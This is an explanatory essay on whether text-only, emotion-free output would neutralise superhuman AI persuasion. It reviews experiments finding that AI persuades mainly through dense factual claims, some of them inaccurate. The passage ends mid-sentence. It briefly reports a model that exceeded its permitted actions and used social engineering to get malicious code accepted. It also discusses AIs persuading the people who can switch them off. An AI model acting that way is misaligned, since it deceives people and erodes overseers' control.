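# Would Text-Only, Emotion-Free Output Remove the Risk of Superhuman AI Persuasion?

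## What would the restriction remove, and what counts as superhuman persuasion?

Persuasion means changing what other people believe, want or do by communicating with them. Advertisers, campaigners, teachers and friends all do it, and computers increasingly do too. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting text. More than a billion people now use AI, many of them for advice. Some of this influence is deliberate, as when a company uses a chatbot to sell its products, but some is accidental. In 2022 Google asked an engineer, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its chatbot LaMDA used discriminatory language, and their typed conversations convinced him that LaMDA was sentient. Nobody at Google had intended this. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) includes such cases by defining AI persuasion as any process by which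 AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intended it.

Many of these systems now also speak aloud, appear as animated characters and express sympathy or affection. One proposed answer to the danger is to remove these features. Under a text-only restriction, the system outputs only written words, with no voice, face, image or video. A second restriction would require the output to be affect-free. "Affect" is the psychologists' word for emotion, whether a message displays it or a reader feels it. Affect-free text displays no feeling or warmth and makes no explicit appeal to the reader's emotions. The question is whether the two restrictions together would make even a superhumanly persuasive AI harmless.

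### The assumption as an argument

The worry that motivates the restriction is a reasonable one. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expects AI to become better than people at emotional manipulation, according to TechRadar's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation*. Someone who takes this for the whole of the problem might reason as follows:

1. AI systems influence people through emotional presentation.
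2. Plain, affect-free text carries no emotional presentation.
3. Therefore a system that outputs only such text cannot influence people to any dangerous degree.

The conclusion follows only if the opening premise is that emotion is the only means of influence. If emotion is one of several, removing it would make the AI less persuasive, perhaps much less, but not necessarily safe.

Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, rejects the premise. He argues that most persuasion works by truthfully showing someone that an action is in their interest, rather than by finding the words that stir the right emotions, as people imagine a charismatic speaker doing. His example is Lyndon Johnson, who as Democratic leader in the US Senate treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades. Johnson found senators the seats they wanted and gained influence in return, although many of them disliked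 and distrusted him. Binder argues that an AI that could search a far larger space of deals would be superhumanly persuasive without manipulating anybody. The analogy is weakened by the fact that Johnson had seats to hand out and a chatbot has only words. A chatbot would need to solve people's problems directly or broker trades between them before it had much to offer, but it could do both in unemotional text.

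### Three things the restriction might remove

"Text-only and affect-free" runs together three separate removals: the channel (voice, face, image), the display of feeling (warmth, claimed emotions), and appeals to the feelings of the reader. Suppose a system with neither voice nor face sends a parent this message:

> The smoke alarm in your hallway is fourteen years old. Manufacturers rate these alarms for ten. Your daughter's bedroom has one door, and it opens onto that hallway. Picture the night the alarm fails.

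The writer claims no feelings and offers no warmth, yet the message uses fear to persuade. A rule against explicit appeals would remove the last sentence but allow the other three, and most parents would still feel something when reading those.

A catalogue by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, gives an idea of how much each removal covers. The team, most of them at Google DeepMind, listed 37 features of AI systems that can contribute to persuasion. Sorted by what would take them away, some of them fall out like this:

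| Removal | Features listed by El-Sayed and colleagues |
|---|---|
| The channel | Intonation of speech, human-like appearance, gaze, facial expression, touch, gesture |
| The display of feeling | Simulated emotion, simulated empathy, professed dependence on the user |
| Appeals to the reader's feelings | Fearmongering and other stirring of negative emotions |
| None of the three | Cherry-picking, anchoring, false expertise, adaptation to the user's views |

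Only the six features in the top row need a voice or a body. The other 31 can all work in writing, and those in the bottom row don't need emotion either. Anchoring, for instance, means showing people a number that pulls their later estimates towards it. But counting features doesn't measure their strength, and six strong ones could outweigh thirty weak ones.

### Who has proposed less emotional AI, and what for

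Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, made one of the clearest proposals in *Chatbots shouldn't use emojis*, a March 2023 *Nature* column. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had just told the reporter Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he did not love his wife. Véliz wanted chatbots to avoid emotive language, especially emojis, because people instinctively respond to anything that resembles a face. She wanted to prevent emotional manipulation and the loss of autonomy that comes with it. She called the rule "a good start" and conceded that a chatbot without emojis can still express feelings in words.

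The best-known advocate is Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. Suleyman (2025), in *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, argues against "seemingly conscious AI", meaning systems that show all the outward signs of consciousness. He says an AI should not claim to feel shame, jealousy or desire, or arouse empathy by claiming that it suffers. He hopes to prevent attachment and delusion, but his "central worry", quoted on the developer Simon Willison's weblog, is that people will believe in conscious AI strongly enough to campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, added that humans might be unable to control a system trained to think it may be conscious.

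Suleyman is not proposing to make AI unpersuasive. His list of what a seemingly conscious AI would need includes persuasive, emotionally resonant language, which he thinks models already have, but his remedies do not target its persuasiveness. He does not want emotionless machines either. Fortune (2025) reported that his team was working to give Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, humour and empathy.

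*Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust* (2025) comes closest to the assumption. It treats humanlike design as the centre of chatbots' power to modify behaviour, and proposes removing it so that companies have fewer opportunities for manipulation. It also proposes stopping companies from using the content of chats for targeted advertising, which would be unnecessary if a plain interface were enough. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, likewise recommends interface changes as a remedy for misplaced attachment and badly calibrated trust. One of its examples is a banner telling users that the system has low confidence in an answer, which concerns the content of the reply much more than its warmth.

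Even the narrower aim is hard to achieve. Francesca Rossi, who works on AI ethics at IBM, sees merit in deleting phrases such as "I feel". But she told IBM's publication that combining natural language, memory and empathy, each added because it was useful, can unintentionally create an illusion of personhood. Su Lin Blodgett, a researcher who appears in Microsoft's *Dehumanizing Machines*, says that written output can suggest a self merely by how it refers to itself.

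### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Much of the disagreement about the restriction is about which kind of influence it should stop. El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" for any influence on belief or action that a person could, at least in theory, resist, which excludes coercion. They divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that instils false beliefs. A system can manipulate without deceiving, for example by exploiting someone's guilt about something that really happened.

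Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" more narrowly, to mean giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as its opposite. The broader usage, which includes manipulation, suits this question better because the restriction has to deal with both.

Rational persuasion can involve emotion. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that good deliberation takes relevant feelings into account, and fear is a sensible response to a broken smoke alarm. Manipulation can also work without emotion, as cherry-picking does. Even rational persuasion can lead to harm. In one of their examples, someone accepts good reasons for giving a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. A restriction on emotional manner would therefore remove only some manipulation, and may also remove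 some honest persuasion.

### Two routes to a changed mind

The elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the early 1980s, is a standard account in social psychology of the difference between arguments and manner. "Elaboration" is their term for thinking about the content of a message. People with the motivation and ability to do this take the central route. They weigh the arguments, so only strong arguments persuade them. People who lack the motivation or the ability tend to take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as the speaker's attractiveness, the speaker's apparent expertise, or the number of arguments.

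In a 1981 experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman gave students arguments for a compulsory final exam. Students who believed the exam would start the next year responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who believed it was ten years off responded mainly to whether the source was an expert. Petty and Cacioppo also argued that attitudes formed by the central route last longer, resist counter-argument better and predict behaviour better.

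In these terms, the restriction removes peripheral cues such as voice, face and warmth. The assumption that AI influence would then fade treats that influence as peripheral, but the restriction leaves open the central route, which the model links to lasting change. It also leaves the peripheral cues that work in print. For example, a reader with no time to check fifteen factual claims may be impressed by their number. Readers who take the central route and think carefully about the arguments can still be misled if the persuader gives them a one-sided selection.

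### Two meanings of "superhuman"

In May 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, announced that "superpersuasion is here" (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 414*). His evidence was an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet steered people towards right or wrong answers better than human persuaders did, a result about relative performance on one task. Elon Musk meant something else when he predicted in an October 2026 post that "super persuasive super intelligences" would "one-shot" many people, possibly himself included (quoted in Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*).

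Expert-surpassing persuasion means changing minds or behaviour more than skilled human persuaders do on the same task, and AI has already achieved it in experiments. Strong superhuman persuasion is the hypothetical ability to move most people to beliefs or acts that no human persuader could bring about. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) sets a bar between the two. An AI would meet it by being meaningfully better than the best humans on several important dimensions, for example by being a better politician than Bill Clinton or a better diplomat than Zhou Enlai. It would not need hypnosis or a trick input that hijacks the mind.

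*Risks from AI persuasion*, a GPT-3-era essay, proposes a concrete test for a strong form of superhuman persuasion. A person is warned that an AI may lie and can fake videos, then talks to its charismatic avatar for as long as they like. The AI passes if, about half the time, the person comes to trust it above all other sources for the next few days. The essay also gives reasons to doubt that an AI could pass, including that evolution should have made people hard for untrusted parties to manipulate, and that deliberate attempts such as the MKUltra programme achieved little.

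It also describes two milder cases. In one, a person forms an emotional bond with an AI companion over some months, and it comes to sway their opinions about as much as a charismatic partner would. In the other, an assistant is so reliably right about everyday matters that the person defers to it where they cannot check, and lets it filter their news. The restriction would remove the avatar and the fake videos from the strong test, and would probably weaken the companion. The assistant would lose very little influence, because its influence comes from being useful.

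### Whom the system would have to persuade

Tadepalli distinguishes two dangers that require different amounts of persuasive power. One is a shift in mass opinion that threatens elections and democratic institutions. Small average effects can matter here, because a few percentage points can decide a close vote. Burtell and Woodside add that a system that talks directly to millions of people could shift opinion faster than ideas spread from person to person, and institutions may be unprepared for such a sudden change.

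The other danger is that an AI persuades people to act on its behalf before it can act in the world on its own. The people who matter here are the few engineers, officials and executives who can give a powerful system access, approve its release or switch it off. A mild case has already occurred. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that during a cyber security test in the summer of 2026, a model went beyond its permitted actions and used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Maintainers mostly deal with contributors in writing and expect it to be dry.

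Averages are a poor measure of this danger, since one person's decision at the right moment may be enough. The people who make such decisions are likely to be better informed and more suspicious than the public, which should make them harder to persuade. But influence over them doesn't have to depend on warmth. Linch mentions the belief that all the other generals support a coup. A single unemotional sentence could convey this belief, and it can become true once enough generals hold it.

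### How experiments measure influence

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to a persuasive conversation or a control group and ask how much they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. If the conversation group ends with an average of 58 and the control group with 50, the effect is 8 percentage points (pp). Everyone may have moved by 8 points, or one person in five by 40, so the effect does not mean that 8% of people changed their minds.

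The choice of control group also matters. With an active control, the comparison group also has a conversation, but on a neutral topic, so any difference between the groups comes from the persuasive content rather than the novelty of chatting with a machine or the effort of taking part.

What people report and what they do are separate outcomes. Burtell and Woodside cite a distinction drawn by the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues between opinions, which are people's usual answers to a specific question, and attitudes, which are their inclinations to approach or avoid something. A 0–100 scale records something close to an opinion in this sense, though researchers now commonly call it an attitude. Burtell and Woodside think changes in attitude are more dangerous because they are closer to action. *Risks from AI persuasion* notes that some professed beliefs mainly signal group membership,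 and these may be both easier to shift and less consequential.

Measures of behaviour avoid part of the problem but have problems of their own. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes an experiment in which AI and professional fundraisers each asked people for real donations to the charity Save the Children. The donations at stake were fractions of a pound, and someone who gives forty pence after a chat may be much more careful with a vote, a salary or a password.

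## How persuasive is AI when it has only text?

The main experiments comparing AI with human persuaders take place in writing. Participants type and read replies on a screen, and never hear a voice or see a face. The researchers therefore measured persuasion under a text-only restriction, though none of them set out to test the restriction itself.

### About level with people at first

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined early experiments that compared AI and human persuaders directly, and found that the two were about equally persuasive on average. They searched five databases up to May 2025 and screened 112 papers. Seven met their conditions, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate comparisons. The average difference between AI and people was a Hedges' g of 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09).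 Hedges' g is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. If scores on a 0–100 scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, a g of 0.02 would be half a point.

About three quarters of the variation between the 12 results behind this average reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Five of the comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, the generation behind the first ChatGPT, and seven used a single written message with no chance to reply. Two recorded only how effective readers thought a message was. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed model, format and topic together, AI's performance relative to humans was about half a standard deviation better in conversations than in single messages. That fits later results but is weak evidence by itself, because the analysis estimates six quantities from 12 data points.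 It also ranks GPT-3 above GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

According to the discussion section, human-written messages tended to be more emotionally vivid and personal, while the models relied more on analysis and coherent information. This is an impression from reading the studies and was not measured. If it is right, the early models were about as persuasive as people even though their text was less emotional.

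### Paid persuaders in a quiz

One of the seven studies was the experiment that led Jack Clark to announce superpersuasion. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had 888 people take a quiz of ten two-choice questions. A fifth of them worked alone. The others chatted in writing with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of 354 human persuaders. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for. In earlier comparisons, human persuaders often earned nothing for success, which makes them easier to beat.

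Quiz takers chose the answer their partner argued for 67.5% of the time when the partner was Claude and 59.9% when it was a human. Claude's lead was small when it argued for the right answer (88.6% against 85.1%) and larger when it argued for the wrong one (45.7% against 35.4%). People working alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when humans argued for wrong answers and to 55.1% when Claude did, not far above the 50% expected from guessing on two-option questions.

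Two further results limit the claim. In a follow-up, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive than the humans overall, although it was when arguing for wrong answers. Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by about one point with each question, mostly on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people had stayed confident of a right answer that Claude was arguing against, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Human persuaders saw no such drop. A text-only persuader evidently loses influence when it misleads people about things they know.

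Liu and colleagues also examined whether wording could explain Claude's lead. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14. People complied more when the wording was more positive, but Claude's wording was no more positive than the humans', so emotional tone in this sense can't explain the lead. The only feature that helped to explain it was the use of words that express certainty, such as "completely" and "totally". That finding is a correlation, so the cause may be something else in Claude's writing that accompanies these words.

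### Voters in three countries

Political preferences should be harder to change than quiz answers. Lin and colleagues tested them in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025). Participants rated their preference between two candidates on a 0–100 scale, then exchanged three rounds of typed messages with a chatbot that argued for one candidate. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the researchers instructed the model to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and participants knew that it would try to persuade them.

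Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her in a study of more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him, although Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs* puts this at more than two. Waldron also reports that chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118). According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, the largest effect was on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. The differences may reflect how settled people's opinions already were, since most Americans had years of exposure to Trump but probably few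 had thought much about psychedelics law.

Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that the US effect was about two to three points, averaged over supporters and opponents. David Rand, a senior author of the US study, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", but larger than one would expect from campaign ads. Waldron reports that the 3.9-point shift was roughly four times the effect of ads that researchers had tested in 2016 and 2020. Campaign ads usually have voices, faces and music, so it is striking that plain typed conversation did better. The comparison is loose, though, because the ad figures come from other experiments with other people. An ad also typically lasts half a minute and can't respond to the viewer, whereas these conversations took about six minutes.

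*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) provides a more direct comparison. It found that newer models persuaded people more than actual campaign ads did, whereas earlier research had found the effects of older models indistinguishable from those of the ads. Claude Sonnet 4 had the strongest effect and Grok 4 the weakest, though even Grok 4 did substantially better than the ads. The earlier research had also used conversations, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the conversational format alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

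### Champion debaters, canvassers and AI on the same platform

An AI that persuades people better than an ad or a paid stranger may still not outdo an expert. Tadepalli describes the trend as a move from parity with ordinary persuaders to a lead over the best humans that researchers can find. The evidence for that lead comes from *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, which first appeared in June 2026 and has since been revised. They ran four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. They preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting the data.

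The first three experiments were about British policy. Each participant rated a proposal, such as keeping the monarchy, legalising physician-assisted suicide or raising the state pension age, before and after a conversation. A web application randomly assigned people, as they arrived, to talk with an AI or a human persuader, or to chat with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic as an active control. The human persuaders were online during the same daily four-hour windows as the AI, so both drew from the same pool of participants. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human, but many could probably guess from the AI's long, almost instant replies. The two sides took turns, and the participant could leave after the second turn. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

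The AI side used models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers told them to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research. The human side started with ordinary people, followed by increasingly expert groups.

| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Effect against control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour and £10 for the top tenth; no preparation | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
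| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000 and a bonus for each conversation; about three hours of practice | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, the same prizes and a similar bonus; three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour and the same prizes; a week's notice | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

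The selected laypeople were the top performers among 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion tournament held over three weeks. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they included four world champions and 11 continental champions. The debaters also chose the policy positions for everyone by voting for the ones they expected to argue best. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The selected laypeople and the debaters were offered a bonus that depended on how well they did relative to the AI.

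AI's effect was about 13 percentage points. Each of the four leads has a margin of error of roughly 1.5 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain any of them. The human results were surprisingly close together. The best of a thousand amateurs outperformed a random person by 2.5 points, and champion debaters added only about one more point. AI's lead over the champions was larger than the champions' lead over random members of the public.

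AI outperformed human persuaders on all ten policy issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 pp. Its lead was larger among people who started out opposed to the proposal, and somewhat smaller among those who knew more about the issue (5.4 pp at the 75th percentile of knowledge, against 7.0 pp at the 25th). This suggests that knowledge of a subject reduces AI's advantage without removing it, which is relevant to the officials and engineers whose decisions matter most. But they also have professional responsibility for their decisions and colleagues who will check them, and knowledge of an issue such as pensions doesn't capture either of these.

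People dropped out of the first two experiments at slightly different rates depending on their partner, which can distort a comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated AI's leads under worst-case assumptions about the people who dropped out, and AI was still more persuasive.

### Coaching, and the best individuals

Chess players have improved by studying the programs that beat them, and persuaders might do the same. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI, read the researchers' instructions to it, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's views. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in an old transcript.

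The debaters did change their style, writing messages that were 19% longer and making about 50% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 pp, which is within the range of chance (the confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 2.5). The coached debaters had the strongest effect of any human group, 9.7 pp, but AI still beat them by 4.1 pp. Before coaching, the gap was 6.0 pp on the same basis, which is larger than the 4.6 pp in the table because the table pools AI's results from all three experiments. The training lasted only eight hours, so people might still learn more over a year, but the result suggests that the debaters weren't held back by ignorance of what the AI was doing. The researchers attribute AI's advantage to the many more factual claims it puts into a conversation, and an AI restricted to human length and speed did lose its lead over the coached debaters.

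An average could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, such as a skilled politician or fraudster, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each human persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments. This produced 318 estimates for 275 people, because coached debaters had separate estimates for before and after coaching. The highest was 9.9 pp, compared with 13.9 pp for AI in the same experiments.

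This result is slightly weaker than it sounds. Persuaders averaged only about 8 to 25 conversations each, depending on the group, so individual results are noisy, and the statistical method pulls each one towards its group's average. When the researchers repeated the analysis without that correction, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI at the 5% level, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance. The data therefore provide no evidence that any human in these groups was better than the AI. The groups included no leading politicians, negotiators or salespeople, and the researchers acknowledge that such people might do better.

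All this is expert-surpassing persuasion, but it is far from strong superhuman persuasion. An average shift of 13 points on a policy question after 15 minutes is large for political persuasion, but most people's view of the monarchy stays recognisably the same.

### Real money

In the fourth experiment, the donation contest that Linch describes, people received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm whose team had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had done best in the earlier experiments. The researchers told it to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

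In the revised paper, AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21 pence a person, compared with a control conversation, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 points. The figures in the June version were 17.2 and 6.4 points, so AI was roughly three times as effective in both versions. According to the earlier analysis, AI persuaded more people to give and got more from those who gave.

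The donors gave real money, but it was a small sum they had just received. Doorstep canvassers normally ask for a regular payment from someone's bank account, and the experiment doesn't show that Claude would be three times as good at getting one. The gains in either kind of experiment also may not last, and follow-up surveys some months later found much weaker effects.

### What the text channel did to each side

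The people in these experiments had agreed to have a conversation for about £12 an hour. Outside a study, many would have stopped reading after the first paragraph. They were also talking to strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much written persuasion happens between people who know each other, such as friends or a doctor and a patient, and AI's advantage over strangers may not hold against someone the reader already trusts.

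The human persuaders were also limited to text, which may have handicapped them more than it did the AI. Debaters train to speak, and canvassers are used to meeting people in person. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human side, and persuaders could not begin a reply while waiting for the other person's message. Outside the experiment, an experienced canvasser with prepared answers would have been faster, and a debater speaking face to face might have done much better.

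This objection is serious for a comparison between people and AI, since AI's lead might shrink or disappear if the humans could speak. It matters less for the text-only restriction. If the canvassers had done better, the gap would have narrowed, but the AI's effect on its own readers, which the researchers measured against a neutral conversation, would have been the same. The AI moved people by about 13 pp using only writing, so a text-only restriction would leave at least that much of its effect under these conditions.

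The same can't be said of emotion, because nobody told the models to avoid it. In the election experiments, researchers told the models to be positive and respectful. In the donation experiment, researchers asked the AI only for facts about impact, but people said it stirred their emotions more than the canvassers did, and they rated it more empathetic and enjoyable to talk to.

These ratings are hard to interpret because people rated the AI higher on all 14 questions about how it had encouraged them to give, including questions about tactics it had not been instructed to use. Some may have liked the conversation and rated everything higher, in which case the scores are weak evidence of what made them donate. Still, given these ratings, we can't safely assume the AI's messages were free of emotion. A concrete fact about what a pound does for a child can move a reader, even when the writer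 was asked only for facts.

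## Does the effect come from emotion or from information?

Researchers can't tell from people's ratings after a conversation whether facts or feelings persuaded them. They can get closer to an answer by randomly assigning people to versions of the AI with different instructions. Some of these experiments compare whole strategies, while others remove a single ingredient, such as factual evidence, and measure how much of the effect remains, which better tests what the persuasion depends on.

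### Eight strategies compared

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reported the largest comparison of strategies. Its three experiments covered 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political positions. In each persuasive conversation, the model followed one of eight randomly assigned prompts (sets of instructions).

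A basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. The information prompt called for plenty of facts and evidence, the storytelling prompt for personal experiences and narratives, and the norms prompt for signs that other people already agreed. Under moral reframing, the model tied the position to the reader's own moral values. Under deep canvassing, a technique from doorstep campaigning, it drew out the reader's views and listened before arguing. A debate prompt used techniques from speeches in the UK Parliament, and a combined prompt described all the strategies and let the model choose.

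The information prompt worked best, moving people by 10.60 percentage points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt, which gave the model no strategy. The second-best prompt beat the basic prompt by only 1.37 points. Moral reframing, where the model appeals to people's values, and deep canvassing, where it hears them out first, both did significantly worse than the basic prompt.

This result counts against the view that AI persuades mainly by appealing to emotion. It doesn't test emotion directly, though, because none of the eight prompts simply asked for an emotional appeal. Storytelling, moral reframing and deep canvassing come closest, and deep canvassing may have failed for a reason unrelated to emotion, since a model that spends its first turns listening has less time to argue. The choice of strategy also mattered less than the ranking suggests. With the basic prompt, the models were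 still nearly four fifths as persuasive as with the best one.

A smaller study kept the arguments the same and changed only their presentation. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes how political scientist Lisa Argyle and her colleagues had a model argue against the views of nearly 3,700 Americans on immigration or schools. Some read a generic paragraph, and others read one tailored to their demographic details. Others had a six-turn debate with the model or a motivational interview, a therapy technique that uses reflective questions to lead people to persuade themselves.

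Attitudes shifted by about 2.5 to 4 points, and none of the more elaborate formats beat the generic paragraph. The motivational interview, probably the gentlest of the four, was often the least effective. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations persuaded people more than single messages, so the two studies' results on format conflict. But neither study found that much of the effect came from a sympathetic manner.

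### Counting the claims

One explanation for the success of the information prompt is claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims the model makes in a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o count the claims, and its counts agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. The prompts that produced more claims also persuaded people more. On average, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30 percentage point increase in persuasion (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.38), so ten more claims would be associated with an increase of about 3 points. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the others, a difference of more than 15.

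The slope has some causal support because the researchers randomly assigned the prompt that the model followed with each person. But they did not randomise the claims themselves. A prompt that asks for evidence may also change the tone, structure or length of the replies, and the slope would then include the effects of those changes as well as the effect of the claims.

The slope also leaves much of the average effect unexplained. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, which at 0.30 pp each would add up to 1.7 pp, but the average effect was 9.4 pp. Perhaps the first few claims persuade much more than later ones, or perhaps the count misses other persuasive content, such as a good argument with no checkable fact in it. Warmth could also account for some of the remainder. The slope explains why some settings persuade more than others better than it explains why AI persuades at all.

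In the later contests with laypeople and debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 conditions, some with human persuaders and some with AI. Each doubling of the average number of claims tended to go with roughly the same increase in persuasive effect. This logarithmic relationship accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions (R² = 0.89). The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it made about 12, and its persuasive effect was 4.2 pp smaller.

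The R² of 0.89 is weaker evidence of cause than the slope of 0.30, although it looks more conclusive. Participants were randomly assigned to persuaders, so we can trust the measured effect of each condition, but the number of claims each persuader made was not randomized. In the conditions with the most claims, the persuader was also a machine that wrote at length and replied immediately. Any other factor that rises with the number of claims would fit the line nearly as well, and 13 points are too few to tell these factors apart.

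The researchers found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words, even among the human conditions alone. This strengthens the case that claims cause the persuasion but doesn't settle it, because the human persuaders chose how to argue, and those who cited more facts may just have been better at arguing.

If the number of claims does matter, each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular reader. Readers might also take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case, which is one of the peripheral cues that work in print. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart. Being swayed by the length of a list is hardly rational, but it isn't emotional either, so a ban on emotional language would not affect it.

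Participants' ratings in the same contests suggest that information mattered more than warmth. When the researchers slowed and shortened the AI's replies, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of how well people felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7. People also rated the restricted AI 7.5 points more human, though it persuaded them less. Words of certainty helped to explain Claude's lead in the quiz experiment, but they can't explain AI's lead here, since the AI used fewer of them than the human persuaders did.

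The human persuaders' own accounts also support this conclusion. In 71% of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or attentive listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones in which they relied on facts.

### More persuasion, more errors

In the *Science* experiments, the settings that persuaded people most tended to produce less accurate claims, so a persuader that works by making many factual claims may not leave people better informed. Most claims were accurate overall. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings broadly matched those of professional fact-checkers, scored 81% of them above 50 on a 100-point accuracy scale. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the information prompt, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it followed other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56%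 and 70% in one experiment, and 72% and 82% in another.

The same thing happened when Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive models, prompts and training methods. These conversations averaged 22.5 claims, four times as many as usual. Of these claims, 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% overall.

Falsehoods might make these settings persuasive, or they might be a by-product of asking for so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it did not become significantly more persuasive (the estimate was a loss of 0.73 percentage points). This was a weak test, however, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. There is better evidence in the comparison across all the conditions, where settings with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

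The errors therefore look like a by-product of making many claims. A model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes may run out of solid evidence and use weaker material. This explanation also fits the result from the 13 conditions, where counting only the accurate claims lowered the R² from 0.89 to 0.75. If readers give false claims as much weight as true ones, leaving out the false ones should make the count a worse predictor.

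Readers seem to have trouble telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. In the expert contests, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. So a system that writes in a dry, factual style can still mislead people, and they may not notice.

### Taking the facts away

Costello, Pennycook and Rand had already found that conversations with AI considerably reduce belief in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists think people hold for emotional or social reasons that evidence can't change. They didn't know why the conversations worked, so in *Just the Facts* (2026) they removed possible causes of the effect one at a time.

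In the first of their two new experiments, 1,290 American adults described a conspiracy theory that they found convincing and gave their reasons. A model turned each account into a single statement, and the participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The average was 82. They then had a written conversation with GPT-4, which argued against the theory, and rated the statement again. These are the four versions that matter most here:

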